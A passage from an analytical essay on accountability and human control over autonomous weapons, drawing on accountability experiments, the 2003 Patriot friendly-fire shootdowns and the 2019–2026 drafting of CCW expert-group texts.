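Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, because most of the experiments were short. This is a serious gap for weapons that might wait weeks for a target. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, whose command included the Army's Patriot crews, asked researchers how to keep the crews vigilant during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" (quoted in Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks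 it is unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant while they monitor an automated system for long periods. If he is right, the threat of an inquiry can't solve the problem, because a lack of motivation isn't what causes it.

The design of the screen can also weaken motivation. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that the interfaces of military decision aids can erode users' sense of responsibility. An army could therefore hold an operator fully accountable on paper while giving them a display that makes the decision feel like the computer's.

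None of these experiments tested accountability with a deployed autonomous weapon or put soldiers in a real attack. They still give some reason to reject Trabucco's premise for weapons with a human supervisor, because students who were held accountable caught more of a machine's mistakes. But they don't support a particular figure for a trained crew, such as the worked example's improvement from 40 to 60 per cent.

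### Knowing beforehand and learning afterwards

Research on how accountability affects people's judgements of other people and of written evidence is older and includes many more experiments. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed it in 1999 and found that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under particular conditions, and that thinking harder sometimes makes their judgements worse.

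Whether accountability changes people's judgments depends partly on when they learn that they will be held accountable. In an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, people read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Some read the incriminating evidence first and others read it last. People who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. So did people who were told only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict. People who knew before they started reading did not show this bias. They seem to have read the evidence differently, which those told afterward could no longer do.

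People who have already committed to a decision tend to respond to accountability by looking for reasons why they were right. A commander who learns about an inquiry a week after the strike on the bus has a reason to search the records for evidence that buses on that road often carried troops. Accountability can improve the decision only if the commander knows about it before the launch, when expecting an investigator to ask about the traffic is a reason to count the vehicles.

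The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people must not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done, and that they need to expect questions from an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. If people know what the audience wants to hear, saying it is easier than working out the right answer. Lerner and Tetlock found that it also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and asks how people reached a decision, not just how it turned out.

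Military accountability often fails these tests. A commander usually answers to a superior whose views are well known. If the general has been demanding more strikes on convoys for a month, a commander who expects to answer to the general has a reason to launch at noon. Wilkins likewise notes that people who answer to managers or voters usually know what those managers or voters think. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. Its results differed considerably from those of laboratory studies, which is a reason for caution about applying either to an army.

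An outside investigator whose opinions the unit doesn't know would come closer to the conditions that Tetlock describes. So would a standing rule that every inquiry must examine what the commander knew about the weapon and the area, whether or not the strike hit the right target. Both measures fit the laboratory findings, but that doesn't show they would work in practice. A chapter in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) considered whether accountability would improve the work of intelligence analysts, whose job is at least partly like that of officers who select targets. The chapter called accountability "no panacea" and recommended carefully controlled field trials before anyone relied on it.

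### Choosing the weapon and its settings

If a weapon has no supervisor, accountability can only change how it is used by acting on the people who design, buy and launch it. Even for supervised weapons, earlier decisions determine much of what a supervisor can do. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), observes that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. ARI proposes certification before the government awards a contract, so that officials and Congress can review the design choices while it is still possible to change them. Engineers would then have to answer for a classifier before anyone had used it in an attack.

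None of the experiments described above asked anyone to choose a search area, a time limit or a weapon. Some evidence from real wars shows whether the prospect of punishment changes what commanders and governments decide, but it concerns massacres rather than the settings of a munition. The most ambitious study, *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (Jo and Simmons 2016), covers 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945, and 264 rebel groups, from 1989 to 2011. It compares the number of civilians each state or group intentionally killed in a year with its exposure to the International Criminal Court (ICC).

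They estimate that when a government had ratified the ICC's treaty, its forces killed about 53 civilians for every 100 they would otherwise have killed. One additional preliminary examination, investigation or arrest warrant by the court each year for three years was associated with a fall from 100 deaths to about 57. When a state strengthened its own laws against international crimes by one step on a four-point scale, deaths fell from 100 to about 61. These figures come from separate statistical models, so they shouldn't be multiplied together.

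Jo and Simmons think punishment by a court is only part of the explanation, because governments also have to worry about donors, voters and human rights organisations. Among states that had ratified the treaty, those that received more foreign aid killed fewer civilians, whereas aid made little difference in states that hadn't ratified. If they are right, a government can respond to accountability even when its leaders don't expect to appear in court, because others can impose consequences.

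The results for rebels are much weaker. In the original article, extra activity by the court reduced rebel killings from 100 to about 83. Jo and Simmons (2017) then corrected a coding error that had duplicated some of the data on rebel groups. The corrected coefficient implies a fall to about 89, and they describe the evidence for deterrence as marginally significant. The correction also suggests that rebel groups may kill more civilians after a state ratifies the treaty, about 70 per cent more based on the new coefficient. The results for governments didn't change.

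The results for governments are hard to interpret mainly because states choose whether to ratify. A government that has already decided to stop killing civilians loses little by joining the court. Jo and Simmons tried to allow for this by comparing similar states and controlling for the type of regime, whether there was a civil war, and past efforts at peace and justice, but they acknowledge that their methods can't rule out unmeasured differences. According to Dancy (2024), some scholars think international criminal law deters at least some atrocities, others think it is very unlikely to deter any, and others think it might increase violence.

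Even if Jo and Simmons are right, their study provides little evidence about careless attacks, because they counted only intentional killings and excluded collateral damage. They would not have counted the strike on the bus. The threat of prosecution that they studied is also unlikely to deter the commander who launches at noon with a 55 per cent risk of hitting a civilian vehicle, since that commander probably isn't guilty under the court's treaty. Discipline within the army is more likely to influence the choice of hour, but Jo and Simmons didn't measure it. They also note that the United States, China, Russia and India don't consistently support the court, and these are among the states most likely to use autonomous weapons.

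In the worked example, accountability would do the most good by changing how commanders deploy weapons, but there is less direct evidence for this effect than for the others. It is still plausible by analogy. If fear of consequences can persuade some governments not to kill civilians on purpose, it may persuade some commanders to wait until midnight, which is a smaller sacrifice.

### What changed after the Patriot shootdowns

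The Patriot air-defence system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The investigations that followed are a good test of whether calling people to account gets problems fixed, because several bodies published their findings and, 14 years later, Hawley described what the US Army had and hadn't changed.

The British aircraft was a Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Both airmen died. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found a long list of contributing factors:

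- The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from all over the world, when they should have been based on the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the airmen didn't know about.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the sky.
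- The crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and not been negligent. Nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

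The army changed its practice before these investigations had finished. According to Hawley, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. The next shootdown began when interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers made ready. The officer only wanted to prepare for a possible attack, but because the system was in automatic mode, a missile launched at once. With no ballistic missile to hit, it homed in on a nearby US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

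Slower corrections followed. The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, and the senior officer who reviewed it added more, including a check of every aircraft's transponder after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The US Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It increased oversight of the decision to fire, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question how the system had classified a target. An army board of inquiry also criticised the training for relying on rote drills instead of critical thinking. Engineers could have found the overly broad criteria by examining the software, but someone had to ask about the crews to discover that their training had taught them not to doubt the system.

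The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, called for changing how Patriot is operated to give its operators more control. Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

Many of the problems persisted after the investigations. Hawley reported in 2017 that the army hadn't substantially lengthened its training, that it still moved crews to other jobs before they became proficient, and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new versions of the software, most often when a test departed from its script. He gave no count of errors before and after the changes, so it is impossible to say how much safer they made the system.

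The case supports the view that investigations can change how people use a weapon, even when no one is punished. It is weaker evidence that accountability caused the changes. Any competent army would have made some changes after three deaths and the loss of two aircraft, and there is no comparison with a similar army that held no inquiries. The aircraft also belonged to the US Navy and a close ally, both of which could insist on answers. A family whose relatives died on a bus has much less power to keep an investigation going.

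### When accountability makes things worse

Hall (2015), a review of research on accountability in organisations, describes the "dark side" of accountability, which has been associated with wasted resources and distorted performance reviews. Accountability can also strengthen people's biases as well as weaken them. For weapons, the most likely harms are that people protect themselves from blame, interfere with a machine that is working properly, or hide what went wrong.

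A commander can reduce the risk of blame without reducing the risk to civilians. Adding signatures to a launch order spreads the blame but doesn't make the weapon's classifier better at recognising a bus. Not reading the test report may protect the commander even more, since a prosecutor must prove what the commander knew. Both tactics are more tempting if investigators look only at the outcome, because even a careful commander can then expect blame after an unlucky strike. Commanders have more reason to decide carefully if investigators examine how they made the decision.

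The supervisor in the worked example intervenes needlessly by stopping good strikes. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that when a system is much better than its users at a task, they may correctly feel that they contribute little, and may interfere more than they should and make the results worse. Outside observers such as managers may make this more likely, because they tend to overestimate how much the user contributed and to blame the user for bad results even when trusting the system was right. Operators who know this have a reason to intervene visibly.

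Institutions can overreact in the same way. After the F-18 was destroyed, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive before controllers can approve a shot, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. It did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. But Patriot had engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and the rule that prevented another friendly-fire incident might have let a tenth through.

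The army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. The recommendation came close to making the officer a moral crumple zone. It could also have taught other officers that aborting is the safe course whenever there is any doubt, which would protect friendly aircraft but be disastrous when the target is a real missile.

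It is harder to study whether fear of punishment makes people's reports less candid, because successful concealment leaves no record. The Tornado investigation is somewhat consistent with such an effect. British and American investigators shared information openly, had witness statements from both sides, and produced a detailed account of an accident for which nobody was disciplined. But nothing suggests that the crew would have lied if the army had threatened to punish them.

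The main faults behind the Patriot shootdowns were known beforehand. The Defense Science Board noted that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. There had been reports of near misses during the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley had warned about relying on automatic operation in an unpublished 1992 paper, and had argued the point with the people who developed the system and its training. An army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Those who had ignored the warnings for 11 years needed to answer for the shootdowns too, but the only reprimand Hawley mentions was for an officer who had a few moments to interpret a false track.

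## How governments have written the two requirements

Governments have drafted most of their language on control and accountability in the CCW expert group, where every state has to accept every sentence. Just Security notes that much-discussed provisions are often cut from the group's reports late on the final night for lack of consensus. A missing clause is therefore weak evidence of what most governments want, while one that stayed in is better evidence because no government disliked it enough to block it.

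### The 2019 guiding principles

In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped draft, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Two are about accountability. Under one, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. Under the other, states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using the weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control.

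None of the eleven principles requires human control over a weapon. The closest is the principle that "human-machine interaction" should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. How much interaction this takes depends on the operational context and what the weapon can do. The word "control" appears only in the accountability principle, where it refers to an army's control over its own people.

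States agreed that someone must be accountable for autonomous weapons before they could agree that humans must control them. Accountability was easier to promise because armies already had chains of command and military courts, and it did not require governments to redesign weapons.

### Two boxes in the rolling text

In 2024 the chair of the GGE on LAWS, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft known as the rolling text, which the group revised until September 2026. The version of 18 December 2025, which delegates debated in March 2026, has five numbered boxes. Box III combines prohibitions with clauses on control, and Box V covers responsibility and accountability.

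| | Box III: control | Box V: responsibility and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Compliance with international law | Responsibility and accountability, and a lower risk of unintended engagements |
| What states "must" do | Take the prohibitions and measures into account in design, development and use | Ensure individual accountability, suppress violations, and have internal mechanisms to investigate incidents |
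| What states "should" do | Limit targets, area, duration and number of engagements; keep the weapon from significantly changing its own mission; make sure it can be deactivated or will neutralise itself | Provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training |
| Role of the chain of command | A way to ensure control | A way to ensure accountability |

The wording on accountability is stronger than the wording on control. Box III describes human judgement and control as "needed", but says only that states "should" take the measures that would provide them. Governments already have legal duties to suppress violations, so "must" in the accountability wording adds little to their obligations, whereas many of them deny that the law contains a separate duty of control. The stronger wording therefore doesn't mean that they care more about accountability. Türkiye told the group in September 2026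 that it took every "must" to reflect obligations a state already had, according to a United Nations transcript.

The chain of command appears in both boxes because it serves both human control and accountability. A general's order not to launch at noon passes down the chain and limits what the munition can hit, and the commander uses the same chain to explain the strike on the bus to superiors.

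Box V's paragraph on interfaces, guidance and training also serves both human control and accountability. A screen that shows the current risk of hitting a civilian vehicle might persuade the commander to wait until after midnight. If the commander launches at noon anyway, it will be hard to plead ignorance at an inquiry.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed this paragraph as a contribution to control because it would help users understand their weapons. Box IV, on weapon reviews and testing, supports that reading. Under it, states would give commanders and operators guidance and training so that they understand what a weapon can and can't do, which is much the same measure with no mention of accountability. The drafters could have moved the paragraph from Box V to Box IV without changing what any army has to do.

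Box V covers what happens after an attack in less detail. It leaves investigations to a state's own internal mechanisms, like the one the US military used after Kunduz. It also doesn't require an army to record the munition's settings or what the commander saw before launching, although an inquiry into the bus would depend on both.

### Which requirement depends on which

During the group's final session, which opened on 31 August 2026, Panama argued that states must keep the concept of human control partly because they need it to determine who is legally responsible for a violation, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). This is close to the view of Stop Killer Robots that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly likewise stressed the role of humans in the use of force "to ensure responsibility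 and accountability", as well as compliance with the law.

The campaign's claim is too strong if taken literally, because a state can owe reparation for a strike that none of its soldiers could control. The claim is more plausible if it is about blaming individuals.

The United Kingdom reversed the order, putting accountability before control. It understood the draft as showing how humans maintain legal accountability for a system and how "that accountability is given effect through appropriate measures of control". For example, a commander puts a judgement about proportionality into practice by setting a search boundary or a time limit.

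Britain and Panama disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by accountability. Panama means finding out after an attack who must answer for it, while Britain means that the law places a duty on a person before the attack. A commander can have that duty, use control to fulfil it, and later have to explain how well they did so.

The ICRC justifies human control without relying on accountability. It told the same meeting that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, though not necessarily the weapon itself, because they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. In its view, states should first prohibit the weapons that are hardest to control and then restrict the rest. In a working paper written before the session, the ICRC (2026) had asked states to keep the draft's prohibitions, which would rule out the first group.

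### Judgment and care in US policy

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that a weapon's design allow the people who command and operate it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The United States avoids the phrase "human control". Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, writing for the Lieber Institute in May 2026, still treated the directive as current policy. The appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the mission. Mako and Al-Thani suggest, for example, that a defence against incoming drones may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition in a city.

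The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. A commander who never touches the weapon may therefore have to answer for the decision to use it. According to Mako and Al-Thani, accountability also stays with the people who design or approve the weapon.

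They add that, in practice, commanders and operators must be able to intervene and override the weapon. That can't be true of every weapon, because the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon also covers those that an operator can't override. The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" in the rolling text and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan gave the best reply, arguing at the final session that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act. If the rule requires only care, a commander who acted diligently has satisfied it, whatever the weapon could do.

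Suppose the commander checks everything and launches after midnight, but a fault sends the munition outside its search area and nobody can stop it. The commander has lost control despite taking care. An inquiry would examine that care when deciding whether to blame the commander, so the American wording would set a test for blame where most states wanted a test for control. The United States could answer that a careful commander doesn't launch a munition that might escape. This is often true, but the rule would then depend on what the commander could have known, and a launch with a hidden fault would still comply.

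Mako and Al-Thani doubt that a flexible standard will hold up in a long war. They cite Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to generate tens of thousands of potential human targets. Operators reportedly approved each one after about twenty seconds. Lavender only recommended targets, so it wasn't an autonomous weapon. But if a twenty-second review can pass for human judgment when a person approves every target, "appropriate levels" could mean very little for a weapon that needs no approval.

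The directive is also only a policy, which the department can rewrite. In 2026 the Pentagon resisted the AI company Anthropic's attempts to add contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons, and insisted on access for "any lawful use". The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI, another AI company, referred to the existing policy requirements for human control.

### The argument over one paragraph

The expert group spent much of its last week on the paragraph about control. The chair suggested changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase could be read as requiring continuous human control. Pakistan objected that, with "human" attached only to "judgment", somebody might conclude that a machine could control itself. In a statement published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of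 Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty also urged states to attach "human" to both words.

The second, more important change in the chair's suggestion was to allow people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", from the attack's anticipated effects, that using the weapon will comply with the law. Pakistan warned that this determination could substitute for control. A state could decide in good faith that a munition would behave lawfully, and so satisfy the paragraph without being able to constrain the munition. The colonel's signature raised the same problem, but here signing a legal opinion would have been enough.

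Norway objected that a decision before launch isn't always enough, because the duty to take constant care can require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore thought this contradicted the idea of autonomy. An air-defence system may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that nobody was asking for constant control. If the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that point.

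Norway's answer is reasonable for air defence, where people can make the necessary judgements when they switch the system on. It is more restrictive for the munition on the road. If the commander learns that the bus has gone back into civilian service and the law then requires a new judgement, the commander can't pass that judgement to a munition without a live link. Under Norway's wording, the commander might have to choose a shorter search or a different weapon.

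States also disagreed about the list of measures, such as limits on area and duration. The ICRC regarded all of them as a minimum, with details that vary from case to case. Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations. Israel called them practical tools and said that control was a possible means of complying with IHL, not a standalone rule of it.

Even the reference to international law was relevant to accountability. Israel wanted the paragraph on lawful use to mention only IHL. Bangladesh wanted it to mention all applicable international law, because state responsibility and international criminal law, which hold states and individuals accountable for violations, might also matter. The United States suggested "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict" as a compromise, which Norway thought would mean much the same as the broader wording.

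### What states adopted

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft and explained that he had deleted a paragraph on manufacturing (United Nations, 2026). Under the corresponding paragraph in the December text, states were not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that can't be used lawfully. Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "shall", which sounded like treaty language, but "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had.

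The chair had also amended two later paragraphs to reflect differences in states' obligations, and cut one of them to its essentials to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters". These paragraphs probably came from the old Box V and included its clause on investigations. If so, the duty to investigate became vaguer in the final days. Armenia nevertheless welcomed the draft for keeping human responsibility and accountability, as well as a responsible human chain of command.

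The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. When the chair presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week, he described a requirement of control and human judgment, meant to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. He listed the measures on responsibility and accountability separately, according to the United Nations transcript. The two requirements therefore remained separate at the end of the talks, as they had been at the start. The final wording used the chair's word order and the American phrase about the law.

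Austria complained at the same meeting that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. A week earlier, it had singled out the deletion of the paragraph on manufacturing, which concerned neither accountability nor human control. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report didn't fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

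Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with IHL, but that states should decide for themselves what form it takes. Under Russia's position, a state could presumably count a legal opinion given before launch as control, and other states would have no agreed standard for objecting.

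The treaty's Review Conference in November 2026 had to decide what to do with the report. According to Jurist, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, but the conference also worked by consensus. The United States favoured voluntary norms and Russia raised procedural objections. The conference failed to agree on formal negotiations, which *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes to Russia and Jurist attributes to both countries.

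The conference settled instead on the drafting mandate for 2027 and 2028, which leaves the instrument's legal force open. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Drafters therefore have to write clauses on the two requirements without knowing whether breaching them will be unlawful.

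### What one clause or two would change

Suppose two armies buy the same munition. One has independent investigators and the other never investigates anything. If control and accountability are in separate clauses, both armies' weapon reviewers can run the same tests and reach the same conclusion about control. The second army's lack of investigators is a failure by the state and does not affect the assessment of the munition.

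If a single clause makes accountability part of control, the second army's reviewers ought to reject a munition that the first army may use. This is an advantage in principle, because it would keep the weapon from an army that won't answer for it, but the reviewers would have to tell their own government that its investigators and prosecutors were inadequate. They might find it easier to accept a signature from the colonel. Drafters could prevent this by requiring the weapon to satisfy each element separately, as the NGO Article 36 recommends, but a clause written that way would work almost exactly like two clauses.

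Separate clauses have a weakness too. A munition that keeps no record of why it dived may still be controllable, and a reviewer who looks only at control would approve it. The accountability clause therefore has to include requirements for engineers as well as for prosecutors. Drafts from the summer of 2026 moved in this direction with provisions for weapons to be traceable and explainable. Mexico welcomed this, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026) transcript, but some delegations objected that such terms had no agreed meaning in IHL. When the chair later summarised the adopted report, he mentioned a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, which helps a commander before launch, but he didn't mention traceability, which would give investigators the record they need.

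Reviewers may also have trouble deciding what to review. The adopted definition covers combinations of weapons and other components, and Aurel Sari warns in EJIL: Talk! that non-weapon sensors and software might need a legal review because they could contribute to an autonomous attack. The more suppliers a weapon has, the harder it is to say who must answer for it. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (2026), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, finds that the expert group's framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities, and calls for continuous legal review of materially modified systems. Such review would help with the case in which small changes by engineers, programmers and a planner together raised the risk to 17 per cent.

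Separate clauses let investigators make a separate finding on each requirement. A state might have kept proper control over the munition that hit the bus but refused to investigate the deaths, or it might have launched a munition it couldn't control but investigated promptly. With a single clause, a government could answer a complaint about either failure by pointing to its good record on the other requirement.

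Whether control is a duty in its own right matters even more when no one is hurt. Suppose the munition leaves its search area and falls in an empty field. The December text requires investigations of incidents that may involve violations of IHL. If control is only a means of complying with IHL, as Israel argued, there may be no violation to investigate. If a binding protocol made control a separate duty, losing control could itself be a violation, and the state would have to find out why it happened. Near misses of this kind preceded the Patriot shootdowns by more than a decade. Drafters of a non-binding text could achieve the same result by asking states to investigate every loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt.
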